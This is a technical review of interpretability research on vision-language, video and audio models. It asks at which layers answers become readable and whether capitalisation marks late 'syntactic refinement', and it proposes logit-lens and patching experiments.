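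The upper layers also seem to make the answer's content more secure. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* found that the correct token's lead in LLaVA-1.5 was largest at the last layer. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) froze, from a chosen layer upward, the hidden states of the image patches that show the object in question. This reduced the final lead of the correct colour or shape whichever layer the freezing started from, even when it was one of the last.

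That seems to conflict with the knockout experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where blocking the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect. The different measures may explain some of the gap, since a lead in score can shrink noticeably while a probability near 100% hardly moves. If the upper layers still use the image to strengthen the answer, they do more than choose its written form, even where the answer itself stays the same.

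### Three explanations for one curve

The rise and fall of "wood" under a rising "Wood" fits at least three accounts of what the upper layers do.

The upper layers may convert the lowercase word. On this account, the model actually represents the lowercase word "wood", and later layers produce "Wood" from it.

The capitalised word may instead get a separate boost. Attention could bring "Wood" to the last position from elsewhere, such as the question, and the lowercase reading there could be a by-product that doesn't affect the output.

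The middle layers may instead hold a concept with no particular spelling, which the upper layers turn into a word. The logit lens always outputs some token, and "wood" is the closest one. Wendler and colleagues explain "flower" this way.

Two interventions on the same pair of photographs would distinguish these possibilities. One photograph shows a wooden fence and the other a metal one, and the question for both is "Is the fence wood or metal?" The first test replaces the last position's hidden state after layer 20 in the wood run with the one from the metal run. If the upper layers produce the capitalised word from that state, the model should print "Metal". If the word comes from elsewhere, the model should still print "Wood", because the question's positions already contain information from the picture of the wooden fence.

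The second test removes only the difference between the spellings and leaves the content unchanged. It takes the direction $d = e_{\text{wood}} - e_{\text{Wood}}$ out of the hidden state, as amnesic probing does with a direction found by a probe. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the two spellings then have the same score at that layer, and whatever they have in common stays. An upper layer should then have trouble producing "Wood" if it needs the lowercase form, but not if it needs only the concept.

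| Explanation | Insert the "metal" state | Remove the difference in spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowercase word converted | "Metal" | "Wood" weakens |
| Capitalised word boosted separately | "Wood" | no change |
| Concept rendered late | "Metal" | no change |

Real results would probably be messier. The last position of LLaVA-1.5-13b may still receive information from the question at layer 20, so the first test would need to be repeated at several layers. The second test removes only a single direction, so a lack of change would be weaker evidence than a clear drop.

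The fixed vector that Merullo and colleagues found sounds like conversion, but it doesn't need the lowercase form. If an experimenter first made "wood" and "Wood" equal, adding the vector would put "Wood" ahead of "wood" even more easily. A fixed capitalising vector would therefore look the same as late rendering in the second test. The averaging method of Dumas and colleagues could distinguish them. An experimenter could average the middle-layer states from prompts that ask for "wood", "WOOD" and the same word in other languages, then test whether a prompt that calls for "Wood" still produces it when given that average.

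Late rendering seems the most likely of the three explanations. Dumas and colleagues found causal evidence for something similar in Llama 2 7B, which is in the same family as LLaVA's language model. Late rendering also best fits the Llama-3 model that shows no lowercase stage, because that model's middle states would only have to lie closer to some other token. But this argument relies on related cases, and the evidence about language may not apply to capital letters.

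The swap between two prompts could also show when LLaVA settles the form. One prompt would ask about the metal fence and request a lowercase answer, and the other would ask about the wooden fence and request a capital letter. The experimenter would move the last position's hidden state from the first run into the second, at one layer at a time. The output would be "Wood" for swaps at early layers and "metal" for swaps at late ones. If swaps at layers in between gave "Metal", the last position would have fixed the content before the form. If they gave "wood", it would have fixed the form first, as Llama 2 did with Italian and Chinese.

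## Are "semantic" and "syntactic" the right words?

"Semantic" and "syntactic" are not the right words in the sense linguists use them. Semantics concerns what words and sentences mean, and syntax concerns how words combine into phrases and sentences. Morphology concerns the form of individual words, such as "dog" and "dogs", and orthography covers the conventions of writing, including spelling and capital letters. "Wood" and "wood" have the same meaning, grammar and pronunciation, and differ only in orthography. Zhang and colleagues therefore have evidence that the model settles the written form late, but not that it settles grammar late.

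Capitals sometimes mark grammar, as in German, which capitalises every noun, or meaning, as in English "Turkey" and "turkey". But LLaVA capitalises the first word of a short answer whatever the word is, so the capital only marks the start of the reply. A one-word answer also has little syntax, because the word has no other word to combine with.

The labels become misleading with Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, the model without a lowercase stage. Zhang and colleagues write that it generates "the syntactically correct answer directly", with no separate step of semantic generation. They presumably mean only that the lowercase word never appears in the readings, but taken literally, their wording implies that the model produces the right answer without first settling its content. The middle layers could still settle the content, for instance by ranking "Wood" above "Metal".

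On a kinder reading, "semantic" means content and "syntactic" means form. Programmers use "syntax" in roughly this way when they call a missing bracket a syntax error, whatever the program computes. The claim then makes sense, but it covers far more than a capital letter. Form also includes word endings, articles, the language of the reply and the use of digits, none of which the experiment tested.

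### A word is not yet a meaning

The word "semantic" also needs checking. When Zhang and colleagues compared attention with feed-forward networks, they estimated the semantic content of a hidden state from its ten most probable words. If that comparison is case-sensitive, replacing "wood" with "Wood" counts as a semantic change, which contradicts what they say about the last position.

A high probability for "wood" shows that the hidden state favours that word. The model may represent the material, or it may have copied the word from the question. The difference is clearer with the answer "right", because a state that represents the direction should also favour "rechts" (German) and "droite" (French), but not "correct", which matches a different meaning of "right".

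So the evidence to look for is several expressions of one answer rising together, say "wood", "wooden", "timber" and "Holz", while "metal" and its translations stay low. Some of that joint rise comes free, because related words tend to have similar unembedding vectors. Suppose the middle layers add nothing but a multiple of the vector for "wood". Leaving normalisation aside, the gains in score then have a fixed ratio:

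$$\frac{\Delta s(\text{timber})}{\Delta s(\text{wood})} = \frac{e_{\text{timber}} \cdot e_{\text{wood}}}{\lVert e_{\text{wood}} \rVert^2}$$

If this ratio is 0.3 and "wood" gains 10 points, "timber" would gain 3 even if the model represented nothing beyond the word "wood". A gain of 6 would be some evidence that the model represents more than the word, but an intervention would be better evidence. In Llama 2, for example, averaging a concept's hidden states over several languages improved the translation.

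The model may also settle what kind of answer the question needs before it settles the answer itself. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports this for text models on multiple-choice and sentiment questions. With the tuned lens, all the permitted answers rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them later. On the sentiment questions, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" first until the last layer, whatever the right label was.

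A patching experiment supports the two steps without relying on a lens. The researchers moved hidden states from sentiment questions into multiple-choice questions. Pythia still answered with A, B, C or D after swaps in early layers, but after swaps in later layers it answered "positive" or "negative", which did not fit the question. If LLaVA works in the same way, a middle-layer state that favours both "wood" and "metal" represents the kind of answer but not yet the specific answer.

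### Three harder cases

"Syntactic refinement" can be read in three ways. On the literal reading, *late grammar*, the upper layers supply endings, articles and word order. On a more charitable reading, *late form*, the upper layers settle everything that leaves the message unchanged. On the most cautious reading, *late spelling*, the middle layers fix the word, including its ending, and the upper layers settle only whether it is capitalized. All three readings predict the same curve for capitalization, but their predictions differ for other choices of form.

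Singular and plural answers are hard to classify because number can be either content or form. If one photograph shows a dog on a bed and another shows three, the choice between "dog" and "dogs" depends on what the picture shows. But if the model completes "Every … is asleep" and "All the … are asleep" for the same picture of three dogs, the choice depends on the grammar of the sentence.

Choosing between "A" and "An" is a different problem, because the choice depends on a word the model has not produced yet. To begin the reply "An umbrella", the model needs some information about the noun, or at least about its first sound. At the last position, the top-ranked word might therefore be "umbrella" in the middle layers and "An" near the top. That would be syntactic refinement in the strict sense, since the upper layers would be putting words in order, and it would be a much better example than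 the change from "wood" to "Wood".

"Yes" and "1" are two codes for the same answer, and choosing between them as the prompt instructs involves neither grammar nor spelling. In the experiment with these two formats, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states diverged in the upper layers. This fits best with the written form being settled late, but the experiment did not track the scores of "yes" and "1". A good control would be to reverse the code, so that 0 means yes. If "1" still led in the middle layers for pictures where the answer is yes, the model would be relying on the usual association between "yes" and "1" before applying the instruction.

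The table gives the layers in which each reading expects the difference between the two forms to appear.

| Choice | Late grammar | Late form | Late spelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" or "dogs", depending on the picture | upper | middle | middle |
| "dog" or "dogs", depending on "every" or "all the" | upper | upper | middle |
| "a" or "an" | upper | upper | middle |
| "yes" or "1" | no prediction | upper | middle |

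Lens readings can lag behind the model's choice, as they do for the output language in Llama 2, so each entry would have to be confirmed by patching between paired prompts.

### Grammar that does come late

The best evidence on real grammar comes from work on verb agreement in text-only models. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied how the 18-layer Gemma 2B chooses between "has" and "have". They used activation patching on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

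The early layers held the information about grammatical number at the subject's position. It reached the last position at layer 13 (counting from 0), mainly through a single attention head. The feed-forward networks from that layer upwards then turned it into a verb form. One neuron accounted for much of this effect, promoting "are" and "were" when its activation was positive and "is" and "has" when it was negative.

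The head's output had one main direction that separated singular from plural. Ferrando and Costa-jussà extracted this direction from English sentences and added it while the model processed Spanish ones. This switched Spanish verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse, while the top predictions other than verbs hardly changed. So the model represents grammatical number in a form that both languages share. This kind of evidence is missing for the meaning of "wood". Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B gave similar results.

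In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's study, a model settles a point of grammar in its last few layers. But they compared two forms of the same verb, so their results don't show whether the model chose the verb before it chose the ending. The results therefore support only the second half of "semantic generation followed by syntactic refinement".

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, break agreement into three jobs: recognise the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the matching form. They tested text models on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and scored each component of the model by its sufficiency:

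$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

$G^{b}$ is the average log probability of "is" minus that of "are" for the first sentence, and $G^{s}$ is the same difference for the second. $G^{C \leftarrow s}$ is the difference for the first sentence when component $C$'s activations are replaced with those from the second. If the three values are 3, −3 and 0, the sufficiency is 0.5, meaning that swapping that component's activations shifts the difference half as much as changing the subject does. The measure would work equally well for capitalization, with one prompt that calls for "wood" and another that calls for "Wood".

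In pythia-1b, a 16-layer model, one attention head and 18 neurons were enough to capture the main route for grammatical agreement. Earlier in training, two other heads controlled agreement, and the model already got 99% of the test pairs right. Different parts of a network can therefore produce the same grammatical behaviour, so it is risky to assign grammar to a fixed depth based on one model.

Other studies find no such clear route. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found no circuit whose removal harmed agreement much, perhaps because several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) located most of the attention effects in GPT-2 Small in the upper-middle layers, but some heads helped agreement while others hurt it, and the paper acknowledges that the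 effects may be noise.

### Articles and other small words

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tracked how the next word of ordinary text ranked at each layer of Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. We would expect the opposite order if grammar generally came late.

Some of this reflects the model's early guesses at common words. But counting only the final time a word reached the threshold gave the same order, so lucky early guesses can't explain all of it.

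The averages are also weak evidence about "an", because they pool all determiners. "An" may behave more like the first token of a long answer, which has to fit what comes next. In the same study, the first token of a three-token fact emerged around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

For vision-language models, the closest study follows whole captions and chains of reasoning instead of single words. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, examined LLaVA 1.5, Qwen 2.5-VL and Llama 3.2-Vision, which brings the picture in through separate attention layers. They blocked attention between groups of tokens over nine layers at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, but had to change the measure for long replies. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, so they compared the $L$-th roots:

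$$\Delta = \frac{\hat p^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100\%$$

Here $p$ is the probability in the normal run and $\hat p$ is the probability with the path blocked. With the root, a 5% loss on each of 125 tokens gives a result of 5% rather than 99.84%.

They then applied the formula to individual words, blocking the path from the picture to the text. These are the frequent caption words with the largest and smallest drops:

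| Model | Largest drops | Smallest drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.5 | that (82%), another (70%), using (60%), near (55%), while (50%) | food (1%), of (2%), to (5%), his (6%), a (10%) |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | showcasing (79%), setting (79%), features (65%), situated (64%), featuring (51%) | image (0.3%), of (4%), depicts (5%), to (9%), a (10%) |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | while (66%), setting (65%), enjoying (56%), another (55%), next (53%) | image (0.6%), by (3%), of (5%), are (7%), to (8%) |

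Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for relations and context depend on the picture, whereas articles, pronouns and prepositions come from the model's knowledge of language. The supplement to *FG-TRACER* adds that in Llama 3.2-Vision, words such as "showcasing" depend on the picture mainly in the early to middle layers, while "of" and "a" depend on the preceding text.

The lists don't divide neatly into content words and grammatical words. "That" and "while" are structural words and "near" is a preposition, but all three have some of the largest drops in LLaVA. "Food" is a content word and has the smallest. Saporita and colleagues explain that "food" usually follows "a plate of" or "a bowl of", so the earlier words are enough to predict it. "While" may depend on the picture because the caption must then describe something else that is happening. The measure therefore reflects how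 well the earlier words predict the next one, which overlaps only partly with the difference between content and grammar.

A drop also doesn't measure when the model settles on a word. The model could settle on "of" at layer 5 or at layer 30, and the word could have the same small dependence on the picture. Logit-lens readings at every word of a caption would show when the model settles on each one, and captions contain plenty of articles and plurals to test.

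### Reading a sentence and writing one

An older and much better-known result seems to put syntax and semantics in the opposite order. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that syntax becomes readable in earlier layers than semantics does in BERT, a text model that fills in missing words.

They trained probes to label words and phrases in a sentence, giving each probe access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score that comes with layer $\ell$, the expected layer for a task is

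$$\bar E = \frac{\sum_{\ell \geq 1} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell \geq 1} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

A task that gains 6 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 6 has an expected layer of 3. Each probe also learned how much weight to give to every layer. By both measures, parts of speech came first, then phrases, then grammatical links between words, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

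This doesn't contradict the LLaVA result, because the two experiments measure different things. Tenney and colleagues tested what information BERT encodes about the words in its input, such as that "dog" is a noun, which is a step towards understanding a question. Zhang and colleagues tested which word LLaVA is about to output, and capitalising "Left" is a step in writing the reply. The word "syntactic" also refers to a different property in each case, because Tenney and colleagues used the uncased version of BERT, which doesn't distinguish capitals from lowercase.

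In one of their examples, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", BERT at first treats "today" as a date. Later layers reinterpret "china today" as the name of a television network, and then revise its role in the sentence. So the order holds on average but not for every sentence, and information from higher layers can correct an earlier grammatical decision. BERT also may not use everything the probes find. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a probe could read a sentence's hierarchical structure from a tiny model trained on agreement, although the model did not need that structure to choose the verb.

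One network can go from grammar to meaning at some positions and from meaning to written form at others. In Gemma's agreement circuit, for example, the subject's number is available at the subject's position in the early layers, and the verb form is settled at the last position in the late layers. LLaVA could likewise go from grammar to meaning at the question's positions and from meaning to written form at the last position. Probing the question's positions for parts of speech and semantic roles would test whether grammar comes first there, but either result would be compatible with the answer's capital letter appearing late at the last position.

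## Does the pattern hold in other models and tasks?

The lowercase stage appears in three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and all three use the language model Vicuna. The fourth, Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, uses Llama 3, and its capitalised answer appears without a lowercase version first. Zhang and colleagues describe this exception in the supplement, but in the main text they write only that other models give similar findings. The studies of video and audio models discussed below give some support for the timing of the answer, but they did not compare capitalised and lowercase answers.

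### One family of language model, three times

| Model | Language model | Layers | Image input | Lowercase stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | Vicuna-1.5-13b | 40 | fixed length | yes |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | Vicuna-1.5-7b | 32 | fixed length | yes |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-1.5-7b | 32 | variable, higher resolution | yes |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b | Llama 3 8B | 32 | variable, higher resolution | no |

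All four models use the same image encoder and similar public training data. Each answered the same six types of GQA question with more than 95% accuracy on the selected set. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in both 7B models as in the 13B model: the answer appears in lowercase in the middle layers and is capitalised higher up. Their text gives no onset or crossover layers for the 7B models, so it doesn't show whether the capitalised form overtakes the lowercase one at a fixed fraction of the depth or at a fixed distance from the top. Comparing those layers in 32-layer and 40-layer models could distinguish the two.

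Three of the four models show the pattern, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the three are closely related. LLaVA-1.5-7b and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b start from the same 7B language model, and LLaVA-1.5-13b starts from a larger version of it. If the lowercase stage comes from the language model, testing these three is close to measuring the same thing three times. Counted by family of language model, the pattern holds in one of two.

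Comparing the four models helps narrow down the cause of the exception. Zhang and colleagues note that it differs from LLaVA-1.5-13b in its number of layers, how it handles the image and its type of attention. The number of layers isn't the reason, because LLaVA-1.5-7b also has 32 layers and shows the lowercase stage. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b shows the stage too, although it splits the image into a grid and encodes the parts separately, as the exception does.

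The remaining possible cause is Llama 3 itself, through its attention, tokenizer, training text or chat format. It uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. I see no reason why that should affect capital letters, so the other three are more likely causes.

Information seems to take much the same route in the exception. Blocking the question's positions from attending to the image produces one drop instead of two. But when Zhang and colleagues separated the image patches, those away from the relevant objects mattered more in the lower layers, and those showing the objects mattered more in the next layers. The transfer from the question to the last position again happens in the middle layers.

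### The line break

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 skips the lowercase stage because it first outputs a line break, which may lead it to capitalize the answer, but they did not test this.

If it is right, the readings for the two kinds of model must come from different token positions. When a reply starts with a line break, the last position of the prompt predicts that line break, so the probability of "Up" could not end high there. Zhang and colleagues report a curve for the capitalised answer much like the one for LLaVA-1.5-13b, so they presumably took the reading one position later, where the input token is the line break. In the Vicuna models, the input token at the measured position is a colon.

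This could well matter, because the hidden state at each position starts from the token there. In ordinary text, a colon often comes before a lowercase word, while a line break usually comes before a new sentence, heading or list item. The hidden state at the line break could therefore favour capitals from the lower layers onwards, before the model has worked out any answer. If so, the answer would already be capitalised when it first became readable.

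But the Vicuna models also have a cue for capitals. Jayakumar and Thilak's audit showed that LLaVA-1.5-7B begins its replies with a capital, straight after the colon. So a cue alone isn't enough to explain the difference. The line break would have to take effect at a much earlier layer than whatever makes the Vicuna models capitalise.

At the position just before the line break, Llama 3 already has access to the whole picture and question, as Vicuna does at the colon in its prompt. It might work out "up" there, even though its top layer still predicts the line break, and the next position could then pick up the answer through attention. A logit-lens reading at both positions would show whether a lowercase stage occurs one token earlier.

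### The wrong spacing variant

Another possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues tracked the wrong lowercase token in Llama 3. This is a conjecture based on how tokenizers work, and they do not discuss it. They released their code, so it should be possible to check.

In English text, a lowercase word nearly always follows a space, so the vocabulary entry for "up" with a leading space is the more common one. The entry without the space appears mostly inside longer words or after a bracket or hyphen.

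LLaVA-1.5-7B prints its answer as a token with a leading space, so lowercasing the first letter gives the common token. Llama 3 would print "Up" without a space, because there is normally none after a line break. Lowercasing that token gives "up" without a space, which is the rare token. The table marks the space with an underscore.

| | Vicuna models | Llama 3 model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printed token | _Up | Up |
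| Same token with a lowercase letter | _up (common) | up (rare) |
| Form most common in running text | _up | _up |

Suppose that at a middle layer of the Llama 3 model, "_up" had a probability of 45%, "up" 1% and "Up" 2%. A plot of only "up" and "Up" would look almost flat at that layer, even though the model had a clear lowercase stage. The description of the method covers capitalization but not spaces, so it doesn't rule this out.

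### If the answer is there in another form

Llama 3 may also represent the answer differently in its middle layers. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers of Llama 2 hold a concept. If the same is true of Llama 3 and of Vicuna, which descends from Llama 2, the token closest to that concept may be lowercase "up" in Vicuna and a different one in Llama 3. Llama 3's middle layers may also represent the answer in directions that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

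This possibility affects the main claim because the lowercase curve is the logit-lens evidence that the answer is available by about halfway in LLaVA-1.5-13b, where the capitalised curve is still low at that depth. If the capitalised curve looks similar in the Llama 3 model and there is no lowercase curve, the published readings contain no sign of an answer halfway up, though they don't rule one out. Yu and Lee's probes place the decision in layers 10 to 15 of a LLaVA-NeXT model that also uses Llama 3, so the model may settle the content there without any spelling of the word being readable.

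Two quick experiments would distinguish between the three explanations. One is to plot all four spellings ("up" and "Up", each with and without a space) in the Llama 3 model, at the position where it predicts the answer. The other is to add a line break after "ASSISTANT:" in a Vicuna model's prompt and plot the same four spellings.

| Explanation | Four spellings in Llama 3 | Line break added for Vicuna |
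| --- | --- | --- |
| Line break sets the capital early | no lowercase form rises | lowercase stage shrinks or disappears |
| Wrong spacing variant tracked | "_up" rises in the middle layers | lowercase stage remains |
| Llama 3 represents the answer differently | no lowercase form rises | lowercase stage remains |

The Vicuna test needs to include "_up", because an experimenter who tracked only the unspaced forms might miss the lowercase stage and wrongly attribute its absence to the line break. The added line break also makes the prompt unusual for Vicuna, so the experimenter should check that the model still answers correctly.

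Another test would be to ask the Llama 3 model for a lowercase answer. If "up" rose directly, in the same layers where "Up" rose before, the answer would have the requested form as soon as it became readable. If "Up" rose first and "up" overtook it near the top, the model would have a crossover in the opposite direction. That would be surprising, because it would mean the upper layers adjust the written form even in the model where they seem not to.

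### Questions that need outside knowledge

GQA questions are about what is visible in a photograph. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues left out questions that need outside knowledge, such as which country a pictured dog's breed comes from, so that recalling facts would not complicate the results. As a check, they then used two datasets of such questions, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA.

They report the same sequence on both datasets, including a lowercase answer followed by a capitalised one. They don't name the model in the text of the supplement, or give its accuracy, the number of questions or any layer numbers. The model is probably LLaVA-1.5-13b, which they used for most of the paper. If so, the result extends the pattern to new questions but not to a new language model.

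The extension is still useful for judging whether the model copies the lowercase word from the question, because a question about the dog's country of origin wouldn't normally contain the answer. But A-OKVQA also has a multiple-choice version, so this depends on whether the prompts listed the options.

The layer where the lowercase answer first appears would be even more informative here. To name the country, a model must recognise the breed and then recall a fact about it, which seems to take more steps than choosing between wood and metal. If the answer still appeared in the same layers as it does for the GQA questions, the timing would look like a fixed feature of the network. If it appeared later, "about halfway" would partly reflect how easy the GQA questions are.

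### Video

Video is a harder test of the timing because the model has to combine several frames before it can answer. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, applied attention knockout to four video models and measured the answer's probability at the last position.

Kim and colleagues took their questions from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark meant to stop models from answering from a static scene. One task asks whether a person is putting on a jacket or taking it off. The others ask what someone did first, what order two scenes appear in, which way an object moves and how many objects are moving when the video begins. Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, as Zhang and colleagues did with GQA.

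Their main model is LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, an image model they trained further on 874,000 video samples. It receives eight frames of 144 tokens each, and its language model is again Vicuna-7B. The probability of the correct option rises abruptly from around layer 20. At about the same depth, the question tokens stop taking in much information from the video.

Kim and colleagues also report that the true option soon dominates, without a gradual phase in which the options compete. This suggests that the model has chosen the content by the time the answer becomes readable. The suddenness of the change is weaker evidence, because a steady rise in score can also produce a sudden rise in probability. Zhang and colleagues plotted false options too but drew no conclusion from them.

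Layer 20 of 32 is 62.5% of the way up, somewhat later than "about halfway". This later onset probably doesn't arise because Kim and colleagues followed a capitalised form of the answer and missed an earlier lowercase one. They repeated the measurement on three of the tasks with the options removed and the answer left as a gap in a sentence, such as "The gray cube moves to the ____." The missing word doesn't begin the sentence, so it needs no capital, but its probability also starts to rise around layer 20.

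The same check helps explain the disagreement over whether the last position takes information directly from the picture. When the prompt included answer options, information from the video reached the last position through the question, and especially through the correct option. When the prompt had no options, some of the information went there directly. The model and method were the same in both cases, so the question format is a likely reason why earlier studies of still images traced different routes.

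### Where the video models differ

The other three models in *Map the Flow* are LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT, which uses Vicuna-13B as its language model, Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT, which uses Phi-3-mini, and VideoLLaMA3-7B, which uses Qwen2.5-7B. In all three, including the two not built on Vicuna, the answer's probability rises once the model has largely combined the video and the text, or shortly before.

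The table shows how much the answer's probability changed, to the nearest percent, when Kim and colleagues blocked a path in the task about opposite actions. They blocked nine layers at a time and averaged the results over groups of five neighbouring layers.

| Model | Blocked path | Layers 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | video to question | −17% | −29% | −9% | 0% | 0% |
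| | question to last | −2% | −5% | −22% | −28% | −6% |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | video to question | −24% | −35% | −16% | −1% | 0% |
| | question to last | −1% | −6% | −31% | −47% | −14% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | video to question | −7% | −19% | −16% | −2% | 0% |
| | question to last | +4% | +2% | −3% | −16% | −19% |

In all three models, the transfer from video to question is nearly over by layer 20, even though the models have 40, 32 and 28 layers. At least for this step, layer number seems to predict the timing better than relative depth.

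In the next step, VideoLLaMA3 differs from the other models because its last position still depends on the question in the top group of layers, which are layers 26 to 28 in this model. The wide window makes this boundary imprecise, since a block centred on layer 26 starts at layer 22. Even so, the last position seems to be collecting information for the answer in the last quarter of the network, which leaves few layers for a final stage that only adjusts the written form. Yu and Lee also found that Qwen2-VL, another model built on a Qwen language model, settles its answer later than the LLaVA models do.

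Kim and colleagues then tested the timing more strictly by keeping only the connections that had mattered in the knockouts and disabling all the others. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, this meant the last position could draw on the question only in layers 16 to 25 and could not draw on the video in any layer. Accuracy on TVBench fell from 51.5% to 51.2%. Disabling the same number of connections at random lowered it to 40.1%.

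This is better evidence than a single knockout, because information can't bypass the block through a neighbouring layer. By layer 25 of 32, the last position has received what it needs from the question, and the top seven layers can complete the answer without more. But those layers might still change which candidate answer ranks highest, since cutting off new information doesn't prevent that.

*Map the Flow* doesn't test the change from lowercase to capital. When Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to look for words at the video's positions, they converted the words on their list to lowercase and the present tense because, they said, "linguistic completion" happens in later layers and could affect the analysis. Their study shouldn't count as a replication of the late stage for written form, since they assumed that stage and designed the measurement around it.

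Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, tested at what depth models stop depending on the video. In four 7B models (LongVA, InternVideo2.5, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision), they blocked attention from the text positions to the video above a chosen depth. Blocking it everywhere above 60% of the depth had little or no effect on accuracy. The layers between 50% and 60% made the largest difference. When they removed the video tokens after layer 18, LLaVA-Video's accuracy on the Video-MME benchmark fell only from 62.4% to 62.0%.

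Those results are consistent with the answer forming somewhat past halfway through the layers, but they measure only accuracy, so they don't show at which layer the answer becomes readable. The models also kept between 48% and 70% of their normal performance without access to the video, so much of their score didn't depend on information from it.

### Words at the video's own positions

In *CIRCUITPROBE*, a different team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to the video positions. For a question about a towel, they took the positions that showed the towel and measured how often the word "towel" ranked first there and its average probability. Both measures stay low in the early layers, rise sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then level off. In LLaVA-NeXT-34B the rise begins around layer 40.

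The curves resemble the one for lowercase "wood", but a high score for "towel" at the video positions means that the model has recognised a towel, not that it has picked "towel" as the answer to "Which object did the person take?" The video comes before the question in the input, so the question can't affect the scores at those positions.

The late rise is also a bit surprising given the knockouts by Kim and colleagues. The question's positions take in most of what they need from the video by about layer 20, while objects' names become easy to read at the video's positions only in the middle-to-late layers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions and partly different models. But the question's positions seem to use visual information before the logit lens can turn it into words, which is another reason to treat a logit-lens onset as an upper bound.

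In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vectors at the towel's positions with an uninformative average. This cut the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on open questions to 17.3%, on examples that the intact model always got right. Inserting the stored vector for the word "towel" there instead brought accuracy back to 82.9%, so the language model can often answer correctly with a word in place of the object's visual vectors. Repeating this with "Towel" and "towel" would show whether the capitalization of the inserted word carries over to the answer, but they did not report that comparison.

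Another result in *CIRCUITPROBE* fits less well with an answer that is complete before the upper layers. Blocking the position that predicts the answer from attending to anything except the object, only in the uppermost of five groups of layers, lowered accuracy by 0.62 in the video-trained model and by 0.44 in the image-trained one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues found that a similar model did not need the question above layer 25. The block in *CIRCUITPROBE* is much harsher because it also cuts off the opening tokens of the prompt, to which many language models send attention that they don't need elsewhere. Losing those tokens may explain some of the drop in accuracy, but the upper layers may still need information from other positions.

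### Sound

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to two 28-layer audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. The inputs were spoken commands, for example to switch a bathroom light on or off. At each layer, they counted how often the three highest-ranked tokens included the model's final top-ranked token.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share reached 40% in the middle layers and rose towards 100% from layer 21 onwards. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero below layer 19 (counting from 0), rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%.

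Yang and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify what the speaker wanted. Accuracy jumped at layer 7 and began to decline at layer 15. The probe and logit lens results don't together establish that the models settle the meaning from layer 7 and the wording from layer 21, because the probes used an average over the audio positions and the logit lens used the last position. The two methods also measured different things. The probes tested for an understanding of the command, which comes before deciding how to respond to it, just as recognising a towel comes before answering a question about it.

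The measure could also miss a lowercase stage, because it counts only the exact token that ranks first at the end. If a reply begins with "Sure", a layer that ranked "sure" first and "Sure" tenth would count as a failure. Kimi-Audio could have many such layers below layer 21, and the published curve would look the same. Counting every spelling of the final word would fix this. Some of the 40% in Qwen2.5-Omni may come from stock openings that suit almost any command, which could be checked by comparing commands that get different replies.

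### Other kinds of model

The comparison of capital and lowercase letters would be easy to repeat on vision-language models from the Qwen-VL, InternVL and Gemma families. The experimenter could use the same GQA questions, but would need to track every spelling of the answer at the position where the model predicts the answer word. *FG-TRACER* already covers a Qwen model, but it measures how much words depend on the picture rather than how their spelling changes from layer to layer.

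A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks in a layer and uses only a few of them for each token. If late feed-forward networks capitalise the answer's first letter, as they do in GPT2-Medium, one could check whether the same few networks are active for "Wood", "Left" and "No". If each answer used different networks, it would be less likely that a single vector capitalises them all.

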